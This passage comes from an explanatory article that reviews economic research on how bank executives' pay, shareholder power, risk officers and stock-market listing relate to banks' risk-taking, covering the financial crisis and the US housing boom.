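Luo and Song tested whether the extra risk was excessive by checking whether it brought higher returns at 242 listed banks from 1993 to 2011. Larger option holdings were associated with more risk but not with higher share returns or profits. The period includes the crisis, so the result partly reflects one very bad outcome. The study also does not measure gains or losses to people outside the bank.

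Luo and Song also repeated Fahlenbrach and Stulz's test of the crisis using the value of options instead of their sensitivity to volatility. With this change, banks whose chief executives held more in options had more risk, more failures and worse performance. The link came from options that the executives could already exercise. Luo and Song read this as a sign of short-termism, but such options are also worth most at banks whose shares have recently risen sharply. Beltratti and Stulz had found that banks with high returns in 2006 tended to do worse in the crisis, so part of the link may have little to do with pay.

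Even so, most of the evidence on options before the crisis links them to more bank risk. *CEO compensation and mortgage origination in the banking industry*, a later study, describes some consensus that executives' equity pay, and especially options, goes with more bank risk. However, a study by Mehran and Rosenberg found that banks granting more options had riskier assets but also less leverage, so they might be no more likely to fail.

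### Did risky firms simply have to pay more?

High pay and high risk could go together even if pay had no effect on risk. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015), in *Yesterday's Heroes*, start from the fact that a share in a volatile firm is an uncertain reward. A cautious manager will accept the same percentage stake in a riskier firm only if the firm pays her more in total. In their model, total expected pay is

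T = u + c + (γ/2)β²σ²,

where u is the value of her best alternative job, c is the cost of her effort, γ is her dislike of risk, β is her fraction of the firm's output and σ is the volatility of that output. If the last term is worth $1 million at one firm, a firm that is twice as volatile must pay $4 million for the same stake, before any extra pay for harder work.

Cheng and colleagues argue that a risky firm may not want to give its managers a smaller stake, even though it could save money that way, because managers' effort can make more difference to results at such firms. They tested this on American financial firms between 1992 and 2008, comparing firms of similar size and type. Managers at riskier firms earned more and did not own smaller stakes. The pay of a firm's top five executives was 0.27 standard deviations higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in how strongly its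 shares had moved with the market the year before.

The previous year's risk could itself be a result of earlier pay, since both change slowly. The economists therefore also used each firm's risk in the year it first listed its shares, and found an effect almost as large, at 0.23. This supports the idea that risk came first, but it doesn't rule out an influence in the other direction, because a firm's founders may have chosen both a risky business and a way of paying people that lasted for decades.

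Other research also suggests that risky strategies persist. Stulz reports from work with Fahlenbrach and Prilmeier that large banks whose returns were one percentage point lower in the 1998 financial crisis tended to have returns one point lower in the next crisis too. Pay contracts signed in 2005 are unlikely to explain, on their own, a pattern that goes back to 1998.

Cheng and colleagues mainly studied how much executives earned, not their option incentives, so their results do not contradict those of DeYoung and colleagues. But they do weaken the claim that executives at Bear Stearns, Lehman, Countrywide and AIG took risks because they were highly paid. Firms with high risk and high pay also had more institutional investors, and high pay was not linked to the usual measures of managers' protection from shareholders. *Did Excessive Pay Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, the Tuck School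 of Business's account, describes the executives as highly paid servants doing what shareholders wanted. If that is right, the pay resulted partly from shareholders' appetite for risk, and changing it without changing what shareholders wanted might achieve little.

### Whose shareholdings predicted failure

In *The Roles of Corporate Governance in Bank Failures during the Recent Financial Crisis*, Berger, Imbierowicz and Rauch (2016) compared American banks that failed in the crisis with banks that survived. Banks were more likely to fail if lower-level managers, or senior managers other than the chief executive, held more of the shares. The chief executive's shareholding had no direct link to failure. They traced much of the risk from lower-level managers to rare, large losses in activities other than traditional lending.

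Fahlenbrach and Stulz had found instead that the chief executive's equity incentives predicted poor share returns, while those of the next four best-paid executives did not. The two studies measured different outcomes, and most of the banks that failed were much smaller than those in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample. The chief executive of a small bank may have most of his wealth in it, which would make him cautious. Lower-level managers have less control over whether the bank survives, so it is less clear why their shares should matter so much. Fast-growing banks may have given out more shares to recruit them.

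### Pay that executives lose if the bank fails

Executives can also hold claims on their bank that work like debt, such as some pensions and deferred pay. Economists call these claims inside debt. Suppose the bank in the coin-toss example owes its chief executive a pension of $10 million, which ranks behind deposits. She gets all of it if the bank plays safe or wins the coin toss, and loses it if the bank fails. A larger profit does not increase the pension, so unlike a bonus with a target, it gives her no reason to gamble.

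Tung and Wang (2011) found that banks whose chief executives held more inside debt before the crisis took less risk and performed better during it. According to Luo and Song, equity and option incentives no longer mattered once Tung and Wang accounted for inside debt. This fits the theory, because inside debt gives an executive some of the same interests as the bank's creditors. But executives who thought their bank was safe may also have been more willing to leave their savings in it, so the bank's safety may explain the inside debt rather than the reverse.

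### Pay rules after the crisis

Many reformers wanted executives to wait longer for their money. Bhagat and Bolton proposed paying bonuses only in shares and options that executives could not sell or exercise until two to four years after leaving office. Bebchuk and colleagues suggested making executives repay bonuses if the profits they were based on disappeared. Lawmakers also gave shareholders a vote on pay, but Luo and Song found that institutional investors favored high option pay, so such votes might not reduce risk.

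A fixed delay on selling share awards does little to stop long-serving executives from caring about the current share price. Bear Stearns and Lehman made executives wait five years before selling most of their share awards. Their top executives had been there for years, so an older award became free to sell every year, and they still had reason to care about the current price.

Making executives wait until after retirement to sell their shares would deal with that problem, but not with risk-shifting. The chief executive with 1% of the shares still does better on average from the coin toss, however long she must wait. Bhagat and Bolton acknowledge that shares stop motivating executives to protect the bank's value once that value is close to zero, so they also called for much more bank capital.

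Britain made banks defer at least 40% of senior staff's bonuses for at least three years, and from 2015 it required them to be able to reclaim bonuses for seven years. Kleymenova and Tuna (2018) found a modest reduction in British banks' risk-taking after the deferral rules took effect. Regulators were also demanding more capital in the same period, so it is hard to attribute the whole reduction to the pay rules.

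In 2016, American agencies proposed a joint rule on incentive pay that would have been strictest for banks with more than $250 billion in assets, as Bhagat (2016) notes in a comment letter. DeYoung and colleagues' results offer some support for that approach, because the largest banks were the ones whose boards had not corrected risky incentives themselves.

The European Union capped bonuses instead. From 2014, a banker's bonus could not exceed her fixed pay, or twice her fixed pay if shareholders agreed. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2023) found that banks made up for the cap by raising fixed pay, and saw no sign that they took less risk. The cap limits what a banker can gain from a successful gamble, but it also shifts pay into salaries, which, unlike bonuses, a bank usually cannot withhold or reclaim after losses. Britain kept the cap after leaving the EU but abolished it in 2023.

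## When shareholder power raises risk: safety nets, bank size and internal controls

If bank owners take risks to exploit public guarantees, shareholder power should increase risk most where those guarantees are worth most. Economists began testing this more specific prediction around 2012. The test helps distinguish risk-shifting from a more benign explanation, that strong owners push timid managers into worthwhile business, which should happen at banks of any size and in any country.

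Laeven and Levine found that deposit insurance increased risk mainly at banks with a large owner. But the safety net also includes central bank lending and expected bailouts, which can protect uninsured lenders. In the earlier example, uninsured lenders who expected the bank to make the risky choice demanded a promised repayment of 104 for lending 92. They would accept a smaller promised repayment if they thought the government might repay them in full after a failure.

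| Chance of a rescue if the bank fails | Repayment that lenders demand | Owners' average return from the risky choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 104 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 96 | 9.5 |
| 80% | 93.3 | 10.8 |
| 100% | 92 | 11.5 |

Owners who could credibly promise to play safe would get 10, so gambling earns them more only if lenders think a rescue is more than 60% likely. Governments are more likely to rescue a large bank than a small one, and can better afford a rescue if their finances are sound. Shareholder power should therefore increase risk most at large banks and in countries with sound public finances.

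### A score based on 44 features

In *Corporate Governance and Bank Insolvency Risk*, Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues (2014) tested both predictions on banks in 22 countries between 2004 and 2008. They scored each bank's governance with data from Institutional Shareholder Services, whose ratings Beltratti and Stulz had used. A bank earned one point for each of 44 features classed as friendly to shareholders.

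| Part of the index | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 25 | Most directors are independent; all directors face election every year |
| Pay and share ownership | 10 | Directors own shares; shareholders approve all share-based pay plans |
| Auditing | 3 | The audit committee is independent |
| Takeovers | 6 | Shareholders can call special meetings; all shares are of one class |

The average score was 25, with a standard deviation of 3.6. American banks' average rose from 23.3 in 2003 to 26.5 in 2007, partly because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the reform that followed Enron's collapse, while the average elsewhere hardly changed.

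The score measures shareholder power only roughly because every feature counts equally. A bank gets a point if shareholders can call a special meeting, which could help them remove the board, and another if its directors attended at least three-quarters of their meetings. Board features also make up more than half of the index. A high score therefore shows that a bank followed the usual advice on good governance, but not necessarily that its owners could overrule its managers.

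### The same bank at different times

Anginer and colleagues followed each bank over time, as Esty had done with thrifts, to see whether it became riskier in the year after its governance score rose. They measured risk by the z-score and the distance to default, both of which are lower at riskier banks. They repeated the test with an instrument like Laeven and Levine's, the average governance score of the other banks in the same country and year. The table shows the effect of a 3.6-point rise in the score.

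| | Basic estimate | Governance predicted from other banks |
|---|---|---|
| A z-score of 16 becomes | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| A distance to default of 6.3 becomes | 6.2 | 5.1 |

All four effects are statistically significant, but the two estimated without the instrument are small. Anginer and colleagues describe the two sets of results as very similar, although the estimates with the instrument are about seven times as large on one measure and eleven times as large on the other.

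The larger estimates deserve little weight. They rely on changes that banks in the same country shared, and the largest such change was the rise in American scores just before a crisis that began in the United States. About three-quarters of the observations are American. The study controls for economic growth and inflation, but these may not capture everything that made American banks riskier in those years. The basic estimate could have the same problem, though less severely because it also uses differences between banks within each country.

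Of the four parts of the index, only the board score had a clear link to both measures of risk in the basic estimates. The lack of a link for takeovers is weak evidence against Ferreira and colleagues' finding that there were fewer bailouts at banks whose managers were hard to remove. Rules on removing managers rarely change, so following the same bank over time reveals little about their effect.

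The sample ends in 2008, so some of the measured risk may be losses from the crisis. But Pathan (2009), cited by Anginer and colleagues, studied American bank holding companies from 1997 to 2004 and found that banks with small boards took more risk, as did those whose chief executive did not control the board. Because those years were calmer, the crisis is less likely to explain everything.

### Large banks and healthy public finances

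The link between governance and risk depended heavily on a bank's size. The next table applies the estimates to banks that differ only in size, starting from the average distance to default of 6.3.

| Bank's assets | Distance to default after a 3.6-point rise in the governance score |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 6.5 |
| $5 billion | 6.2 |
| $100 billion | 5.8 |
| $1 trillion | 5.6 |

Banks with better scores were less risky if they had assets below about $2.5 billion, and riskier if they were larger. This fits the theory, because few lenders to a small bank can expect a special rescue. It might also help explain a conflicting result from Cornett, McNutt and Tehranian (2010), who found that, among about 300 listed American banks, those with more independent boards did better in the crisis. Many listed American banks are small, so shareholder-friendly boards may have protected them.

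The effect also depended on public finances. In a country with a balanced budget, a 3.6-point rise in the score lowered the distance to default by about 0.3. The effect disappeared where the government had a deficit of about 3.3% of GDP. This test is less convincing than the one for size because all American banks share the same budget balance in any given year, so the result may partly reflect other changes in the United States from year to year.

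Neither pattern appeared clearly in the z-score. The distance to default may show them more easily because it uses share prices, but a result that depends on the measure is less reliable. But when Anginer and colleagues combined the two conditions, they found on both measures that shareholder-friendly governance was linked to more risk at large banks in countries with stronger public finances.

### How the banks became riskier

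Banks with higher scores had more volatile assets and more borrowers who had stopped repaying. When the score was 3.6 points higher, bad loans were higher by roughly 0.2 to 0.5% of all loans, a lot compared with an average of 1.2%. Capital was lower by less than 0.2% of assets, compared with an average of 7.8%. Banks with higher scores did not grow faster, lend a clearly larger share of their assets or rely more on fees, so the additional risk seems to have come mainly from the quality of their loans and investments rather than from a different type of business.

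Some evidence also suggests that during economic booms these banks expanded lending more, while their capital became thinner and they reported fewer bad loans. Anginer and colleagues suspect that the banks understated bad loans so that they could keep lending. The figures alone cannot show this, because rapid lending also reduces the proportion of bad loans until the new borrowers start missing payments.

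The economists then estimated the value of the public guarantee by treating it as a put option, as Merton had. It averaged 0.04 cents a year per dollar of bank debt, or about $43 million a year for a bank with $100 billion of debt.

The value of such an option is very sensitive to risk. If a bank has debts of 92 and assets of 100 with a volatility of 4% a year, the guarantee is worth about 0.03 cents per dollar of debt. At a volatility of 5%, it is worth about 0.10 cents. A small rise in the volatility of a bank's assets can therefore more than triple what its owners gain from the guarantee.

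The guarantee was worth more at banks with higher governance scores, especially large ones. We would expect this if shareholders were shifting risk to the public, but it adds little independent evidence because the calculation uses the same estimates of asset value and volatility as the distance to default. A bank that looks risky on one measure will usually look risky on the other. The calculation also measures what a full guarantee would be worth, not how likely the government was to honor it.

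### Testing whether governance was the cause

Shareholders who like risk might choose both a shareholder-friendly board and a risky strategy. In that case, governance would be correlated with risk without causing it. Following the same bank over time does not solve this problem if its shareholders change.

Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues (2018), in *Corporate governance of banks and financial stability*, examined how bank risk changed around a regulatory change in governance that the banks had not chosen. The result supported their earlier findings. This kind of test is stronger than comparing banks that chose their own boards, provided nothing else changed the affected banks' risk at the same time.

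The article also compares banks with nonfinancial companies, where shareholder-friendly governance can increase risk too. John, Litov and Yeung (2008) found that nonfinancial companies took more risk and grew faster in countries that protected investors better, probably because their managers had previously been too cautious. The comparison helps to show whether the safety net adds to this general effect, and the results also supported the article's finding for banks.

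Shareholder-friendly governance was also associated with more systemic risk, the danger that a bank adds to the financial system. This matters because a bank's own chance of failure does not measure how much its failure would harm others. The article again reports higher risk at larger banks and in countries with generous safety nets, and attributes it to banks trying to shift risk toward taxpayers.

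The 2014 paper concludes that governments should fix the safety net first, and that the case for strengthening shareholders would then be much stronger. That order makes sense if the guarantee is the main reason owners want too much risk. But fixing the safety net would not be enough if a bank's failure also harmed people not covered by any guarantee, because owners would still have no reason to take that harm into account.

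### Governance and bank capital

*Corporate governance and bank capitalization strategies* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues, 2015) compared the capital of banks in the same country and year. Banks with boards of 9 to 12 members, which the index treats as the most effective size, had less capital relative to total assets. So did banks without takeover defences, although the result reversed among the much smaller number of banks outside the United States.

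The banks with medium-sized boards did not have clearly less capital by regulators' measures, which count risky assets more heavily than safe ones. The economists infer that these banks borrowed more but also held more assets that the rules treat as safe, such as government bonds. Such a bank can meet its capital requirement and still have little capital to absorb losses if those assets fall in value.

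Other results were weaker. The proportion of independent directors had no clear link to capital in the banks' accounts. Banks that separated the roles of chief executive and chairman had less capital on only one of five measures, and the evidence for that was weak. In October 2013, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, gave up chairing its main banking subsidiary at a regulator's prompting. The paper warns that this change might have increased risk, but its evidence supports only a mild version of that warning.

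The link between governance and thinner capital was not clearly stronger in countries with sound public finances. It was stronger there for some board features but weaker for takeover defences. Anginer and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive and acknowledge they cannot establish that governance caused the thinner capital.

Executives paid in shares did not always behave like diversified owners. Chief executives whose shareholdings were large relative to their cash pay ran banks with more capital, perhaps to protect their own wealth. Among American banks, those whose chief executives would gain more from a volatile share price had less capital. Both findings fit the earlier distinction between equity and option incentives. But chief executives with more of their wealth in the bank were also more likely to keep paying shareholders after large losses, which used up capital the bank needed.

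Banks with medium-sized boards tended to cut these payments after large losses. They may have had to, either because they started with less capital or because regulators insisted. Either way, directors who served shareholders well in good times could not always do so in a crisis. Erkens and colleagues had found the same when firms with independent boards raised new capital.

### Laws that let directors consider other people

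A British parliamentary commission proposed a more direct change in 2013, recommending that bank directors put the bank's safety ahead of its shareholders' interests. Some American states had already taken a milder step by passing constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider the interests of employees, creditors and others as well as shareholders. States passed these laws at different times, so economists can compare changes at banks in states that had just passed one with changes at banks elsewhere.

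*Does bank stakeholder orientation enhance financial stability?* (Leung, Song and Chen, 2019) found that banks covered by the laws took significantly less risk. They raised capital and shifted lending to safer borrowers, and they later did better in crises. The study is useful evidence because it tests the prediction in reverse, using banks whose directors no longer had to put shareholders first.

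The laws had no clear effect on the average bank's performance, but performance improved at banks that had been taking excessive risk. If that risk had only moved money from the public to shareholders, reducing it should have hurt shareholders. Some of the risk may therefore have been bad for shareholders too, as in the cases where executives pursued short-term gains.

In *Stakeholder Orientation and the Cost of Debt*, Gao, Li and Ma studied the same laws across companies generally and found that lenders charged significantly less interest after a state adopted one. Jensen and Meckling's theory predicts this if lenders expect less risk-shifting. But Gao, Li and Ma also found that the laws reduced the threat of takeovers, and a weaker threat protects managers from shareholders.

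We therefore cannot tell whether banks became safer because directors cared more about depositors and other creditors, or because managers had less to fear from shareholders. Both explanations involve weaker pressure from owners, so both support the main finding, but they suggest different reforms. If banks became safer because the takeover threat weakened, rewriting directors' duties might do little while shareholders could still replace directors just as easily.

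A law is also a better test than a bank's own choice of governance, though states don't pass laws at random. Companies can lobby for laws they want, and some states might have acted when local businesses were under unusual pressure.

### Risk officers with real authority

Good governance can also mean limiting how much risk a bank can take. Many banks have a chief risk officer, an executive who tracks the bank's total exposure and can object to dangerous business. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied whether banks with a powerful risk officer did better in the crisis. They measured risk management with an index of five features, including whether the risk officer was one of the bank's top executives.

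*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) describes the results of an earlier version of that study, which covered 74 large American bank holding companies. Those with stronger risk management in 2006 held fewer mortgage securities without government backing and traded fewer derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other prices. They also had fewer bad loans and earned better returns for the risk they took in 2007 and 2008. The lower exposure to mortgage securities is especially informative because it shows that the banks differed in what they did as well as in how they fared.

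Aebi and colleagues tested whether it mattered who the risk officer reported to. They had detailed data on 85 large American banks, whose shares lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. The table compares banks that were similar in size, capital and other measured features.

| Arrangement in 2006 | Difference in share return |
|---|---|
| Risk officer reports to the board | 24 points higher |
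| Risk officer reports to the chief executive | 28 points lower |
| Risk committee that meets four times a year | 12 points lower |
| Risk committee that meets eight times a year | 8 points higher |

The first two rows compare these banks with those that had neither arrangement, and the last two compare them with banks that had no separate risk committee. Simply having a risk officer among the top executives made no clear difference.

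Aebi and colleagues explain the result by a conflict of interest. A chief executive who wants the bank to grow may ignore or soften a warning from a subordinate. An officer who reports to the board can take the warning directly to the directors, which makes it harder for the executive to hide risks from them.

The estimates for the reporting line rest on only 13 banks, seven with a risk officer who reported to the board and six with one who reported to the chief executive. The 24-point advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 41 points. It is also hard to see why having a risk officer who reports to the chief executive would be so much worse than having neither arrangement. Banks with more complicated or dangerous businesses may have been more likely to appoint one.

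Careful banks may similarly have chosen to give their risk officers more authority. The results changed little when the economists controlled for how each bank's shares did in the 1998 crisis, so a long-standing difference in caution is less likely to explain them. Even so, the small numbers make this much weaker evidence than the studies of shareholder power.

In the same study, banks with more of their shares held by large shareholders did worse. In its broader sample of 372 banks, banks with more independent directors or more directors who had worked in finance also did worse, although these two links were less consistent in other versions of the test. Financial knowledge helps directors find dangers but can also help them find profitable risks.

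These results are compatible with the finding that shareholder power increases risk. A risk officer's job is to limit risk, including risk that shareholders would welcome, and having one does not give shareholders more votes or make managers easier to replace. Aebi and colleagues point out that an officer who had forced a bank to hold back before 2007 would have lowered its profits relative to its competitors' and might have hurt its share price.

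This also limits how much a risk officer can do alone. A board that doesn't know about a risk may stop it once the officer reports it, but a board that wants the risk because it benefits shareholders can overrule the officer. Internal controls therefore work best against risks that executives hide or underestimate. They can restrain deliberate risk-shifting only if the officer has some protection against the board or a regulator enforces the limits.

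The Dodd-Frank Act required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to set up a risk committee on the board. Aebi and colleagues' results suggest that having a committee may not be enough. In their estimates, banks with a risk committee did better than banks without one only if the committee met at least seven times a year, and the average committee met about four times.

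## Evidence from stock market listings and the housing boom, published 2025 and 2026

Most of the modern studies compare banks that chose their own directors and pay, so it is hard to tell from them whether shareholder power or risk came first. Two studies published in 2025 and 2026 compare banks whose shares trade on the stock market with banks whose shares do not, which is a clearer difference.

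A private bank often has only a few owners, who run it themselves. Listing its shares brings in outside shareholders who can vote, sell or accept a takeover offer, and it gives managers a share price to worry about. But banks choose whether to list. A bank in a fast-growing town might list to pay for more mortgages, and lending there might have become riskier even if the bank had stayed private. Almazan, Swem and colleagues (2025), in *Access to Capital and the IPO Decision*, found that American firms that need more outside capital are more likely to list. Researchers who simply compare listed and private banks could therefore mistake the effects of growth for the effects of shareholders.

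### Listed and private banks of similar size

Kwan (2004), in *Testing the Strong-Form of Market Discipline*, asked whether banks are safer when their shares trade publicly, because regulators, borrowers and trading partners can see signs of trouble in the price. He compared listed and private American bank holding companies of similar size from 1986 to 2001. The two groups had similar levels of bad loans and capital, and their profits were about equally volatile. But examiners rated the listed banks worse, by about 0.1 points overall and 0.25 to 0.3 points among the smallest banks, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

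Kwan also followed as many as 136 banks that listed or went private during those years. A bank tended to have more loan losses and less capital when it was listed than when it was private, relative to similar banks that never changed status. Its profits varied less when it was listed, though perhaps only because listed banks smooth the profits they report. Its rating did not clearly change.

In *Risk and Return of Publicly Held versus Privately Owned Banks* (2004), Kwan reports that listed banks were less profitable and held more capital. The extra capital appears in simple comparisons of smaller banks, but disappears in his other paper once he controls for year and region.

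A study covering a longer period found a larger difference. In *Are listed banks riskier than private banks?* (2025), Mehran, Patel and Sorokina compared listed and private banks of similar size between 1987 and 2019. Listed banks were riskier before the financial crisis. During the crisis, risk rose at both kinds of bank, but more at listed ones. Listed banks may no longer have been riskier after the crisis, and the economists suggest that tougher regulation helped close the gap.

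Listed banks were nevertheless less likely to fail in the crisis, according to the economists' own summary, *Are Listed Banks Riskier Than Private Banks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). One possible reason is that a listed bank can more easily sell new shares after a loss. The summary includes the z-score among the measures on which listed banks looked riskier, but also reports that they had higher z-scores, which would make them safer.

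### Banks that planned to list and then withdrew

None of these comparisons removes the effect of whatever led a bank to list. To address this, Falato and Scharfstein (2025), in *The Stock Market and Bank Risk‐Taking*, compared banks that listed with banks that filed to list but withdrew for plausibly unrelated reasons. Both groups wanted to list, so a local housing boom or a need for capital should have affected them similarly. The sample covers 528 banks in 276 holding companies between 1990 and 2012, according to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect.

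Falato and Scharfstein measured risk with the confidential ratings that examiners give a bank after inspecting it on site. Examiners score its capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements, then give an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A rating of 3 or worse counts as weak. Because examiners judge how well managers control risk, a rating can worsen before any loans go bad.

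Banks' ratings worsened after they listed, compared with those of banks that had withdrawn their plans to list. An earlier draft, Falato and Scharfstein (2016), estimated the drop at 0.22 points in the decade before the crisis, equivalent to 22 of every 100 banks falling a full grade. The published effect may differ in size because the draft also counted private banks bought by listed companies, while the published comparison uses only listings.

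The draft found that the banks' accounts changed too. Their capital ratios fell, they moved into riskier assets without growing overall, and they relied more on short-term funding, which lenders can withdraw quickly. This is evidence against the explanation that examiners are simply stricter with listed banks, because stricter examiners would be expected to push these figures in the opposite direction.

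A bank that discovered problems in its loans might cancel its listing and become more careful, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups. In the 2016 draft, Falato and Scharfstein therefore relied on chance differences in timing. Banks were more likely to complete a deal if bank shares generally did well in the two months after they announced it. Such a short movement in other banks' shares should have little effect on how much risk one bank takes years later. Using only this variation, they estimated a deterioration of 0.30 points. Bank share returns a year before or after the announcement did not predict later ratings, which supports the method.

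They also checked whether takeovers themselves make banks riskier. Ratings worsened by about 0.1 points more when a listed bank bought a private one than in takeovers that left the bank's status unchanged. This effect is in the same direction as the main estimate but less than half its size.

The main weakness is the small number of withdrawn listings. An even earlier draft, Falato and Scharfstein (2015), had 406 banks that listed but only 45 that withdrew. The published sample is somewhat larger, but it probably still includes far fewer banks that withdrew than banks that listed.

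### Profits rose and then fell

The published study finds that the additional risk improved short-term performance at the expense of long-term performance. The 2016 draft gives figures for return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of the owners' money. The table shows how return on equity changed after a bank moved onto the stock market, relative to banks whose deals had fallen through. The average quarterly return was 2.9%.

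| Time since the move | Change in quarterly return on equity |
|---|---|
| 18 months | +0.9 percentage points |
| 3 years | −0.6 points |
| 4 years | −1.1 points |

A bank that started at the average would therefore have earned 3.8% a quarter after 18 months but 1.8% after four years. Return on assets moved similarly, so a change in the amount of equity cannot explain the pattern. The banks that had moved onto the market also had lower profits and more bad loans in the financial crisis.

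Over the calm years as a whole, however, these banks did no worse than the others. This may be why Kwan found so little difference in bad loans and profits, which reveal risk only after something has gone wrong. His finding that examiners rated listed banks worse agrees with the newer study. He found no clear change in ratings when the same bank changed status, which does not agree with it, but he compared those banks with ones that had never changed status, not with ones that had tried to list.

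### How short-termism works

Falato and Scharfstein think listed banks take more risk because of short-termism. They rely on *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989), which explains how managers can damage a company to support its share price even when investors know that managers are doing this.

Suppose investors value a bank at ten times its normal yearly profit, which they have to estimate from the profit it reports. A bank with a normal profit of 10 is worth 100. It can report 11 this year by relaxing its lending standards, but the extra loans will later cost it 3. The bank is then worth 98 (100 + 1 − 3).

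| Lending standards | What investors assume | Reported profit | Market value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | Kept | 11 | 110 | 98 |
| Relaxed | Relaxed | 11 | 98 | 98 |
| Kept | Relaxed | 10 | 88 | 100 |

At first, investors take the 11 as a sign of a stronger bank and value it at 110. Once they learn that banks relax their standards, they treat a reported 11 as a normal profit of 10 and correctly value the bank at 98.

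The bank still has a reason to relax its standards, even though doing so no longer fools anyone. If it keeps its standards, it reports a profit of 10. Investors cannot see the quality of its loans, so they assume that it has relaxed its standards like other banks and that its normal profit is only 9. They value it at 88, even though it is worth 100. A manager who cares about today's share price relaxes the standards to get 98 instead of 88, and shareholders who keep their shares lose 2.

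People often argue that stock market pressure for quick profits makes companies too cautious, because risky long-term research lowers current profit. Banks differ because a risky loan pays more interest immediately, while any default comes later. The pressure may therefore affect banks differently from other listed companies, including AI companies that spend heavily on research.

*Executive Compensation and Short-Termist Behavior in Speculative Markets* (Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006) explains why shareholders might want managers to behave this way. In its model, the market overvalues short-term performance, as in the first row of the table. Shareholders who sell at 110 make 10 more than they would if the bank had kept its standards, so they have reason to reward managers for a high current price. The buyers pay 110 for shares worth 98 and lose 12.

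### Mortgage lending in the housing boom

The second study, *Bank Risk-Taking and the Real Economy* (Falato, Favara and Scharfstein, 2026), found that listed banks expanded mortgage lending and relaxed their standards much more than private banks during the American housing boom. A draft with the same title (Falato, Favara and Scharfstein, 2019) gives these figures.

| Draft estimate | Listed banks relative to private banks | Sample average |
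|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in mortgage lending, 2003–2006 | 9 percentage points higher | 7.6% |
| Mortgage applications rejected, 2003–2006 | 2.5 points lower | 23% |
| Mortgages at least 90 days late at some point in 2007–2010 | 1.4 to 1.5 points higher | 13% |
| Mortgages entering foreclosure in 2007–2010 | 1.1 points higher | 12% |

The figures on lending and rejections come from 3,693 banks that were either listed or private throughout 1999 to 2006. Falato and colleagues compared banks in the same county and year, so a rise in local demand for housing should have affected both groups. Mortgage lending by the two groups moved closely together until 2002. It then rose sharply at listed banks but hardly changed at private ones.

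By the draft's estimate, total lending in the sample would have shrunk by about 2.5% a year during the boom, instead of growing by about 7%, if listed banks had expanded only as fast as private ones. This probably overstates listed banks' effect on total lending, because it assumes that private banks would have made none of the missing loans.

Listed banks also made more loans to people with poor credit records or high debts, and more loans that covered most of a home's price. Their mortgages were more likely to go bad even when compared with others that had similar credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. Listed banks had evidently taken some risks that the usual figures did not show, as Stein's model would predict. This evidence is weaker than that on lending growth, because the loan data begin too late to show whether listed banks' mortgages were already performing worse before the boom.

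Listed banks are much larger on average, so size could have explained their faster growth. The 2019 draft included several checks for this, such as comparing only banks within the same range of sizes and giving less weight to the largest listed ones, and the difference in lending growth hardly changed. Listed banks also did not lend more simply because they could sell the mortgages to other investors. The share they sold rose by less than at private banks, and the difference in lending also appeared where banks sold none.

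The published article concludes that institutional ownership and equity pay caused the increase in risk by making banks focus more on short-term share performance. The evidence comes from differences between banks and from a quasi-experiment, a situation in which outside events create conditions similar to an experiment. The finding on institutional investors agrees with the cross-country results of Erkens and colleagues.

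The draft had relied mainly on the words that chief executives used. Among listed banks, mortgage growth was about 11 points higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in how often executives used short-term rather than long-term language. This measure is rough, because a bank's chief executive may say "short-term" when talking about interest rates or funding. But the draft also reported faster growth at banks whose chief executives or institutional investors traded their shares more often.

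### Who loses from the extra risk?

Shareholders who keep their shares lose from short-termism, because relaxed lending standards leave them with a bank worth 98 instead of 100. But they gain from risk-shifting, as in the earlier coin toss, which gave them 11.5 on average instead of 10.

The evidence on investors and pay favors short-termism over risk-shifting as an explanation. In the published study, Falato and Scharfstein found that risk increased more after a listing if the bank's investors cared more about short-term performance or its chief executive had more short-term pay. Risk-shifting alone would not predict this, because an owner gains from deposit insurance even if she holds her shares for decades. However, the pattern is only a correlation, and investors who trade often may seek out banks that they expect to grow aggressively.

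The later fall in profits also suggests, but doesn't prove, that long-term owners lost money overall. A bank that gambles with insured deposits may also do well at first, and the early profits could have outweighed the later losses.

Other results fit both explanations. In the 2016 draft, risk rose more at newly listed banks with smaller boards, fewer insiders on the board and fewer takeover defences. These features put more pressure on managers to raise the share price quickly, but they also help shareholders who want the bank to exploit deposit insurance. Falato and Scharfstein point out that securities regulators promote such features while bank regulators try to limit risk.

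The best evidence for risk-shifting still comes from Laeven and Levine and from Anginer and colleagues, who found that shareholder power increased risk most where public guarantees were likely to be worth most. Short-termism doesn't obviously explain that pattern.

Both motives may have been present when thrifts acquired shareholders in the 1980s. Falato and Scharfstein note that mutual thrifts often listed their shares when they converted to stock ownership. Pressure from the stock market might therefore explain part of the increase in risk that Esty found.

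An, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *The Fed Put and Bank Risk-Taking*, used option prices to measure how Federal Reserve announcements changed the risk of a large fall in each bank's share price. When that risk fell for a bank, it lent more to risky firms over the next three weeks and offered easier terms. The effect was concentrated among banks with short-term pay and in competitive loan markets. If bankers expect the central bank to protect them from the worst outcomes, short-term pay may make them quicker to take advantage of that protection.

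### Other reasons for listed banks to take more risk

Some explanations are more benign. Diversified investors can bear more risk than the few owners of a private bank. A listed bank can also raise capital more cheaply after a loss, so it can take more risk to begin with. In either case, the extra risk could benefit shareholders without harming anyone else.

The 2016 draft could not rule out these explanations. According to Alpha Architect, the published version largely rejects them, because risk also rose at banks that raised little new equity, did not diversify by buying other banks and had no large share sales by insiders. The mortgage study provides some further evidence, because all listed banks can sell shares to diversified investors, yet those with signs of a short-term focus expanded their lending the most.

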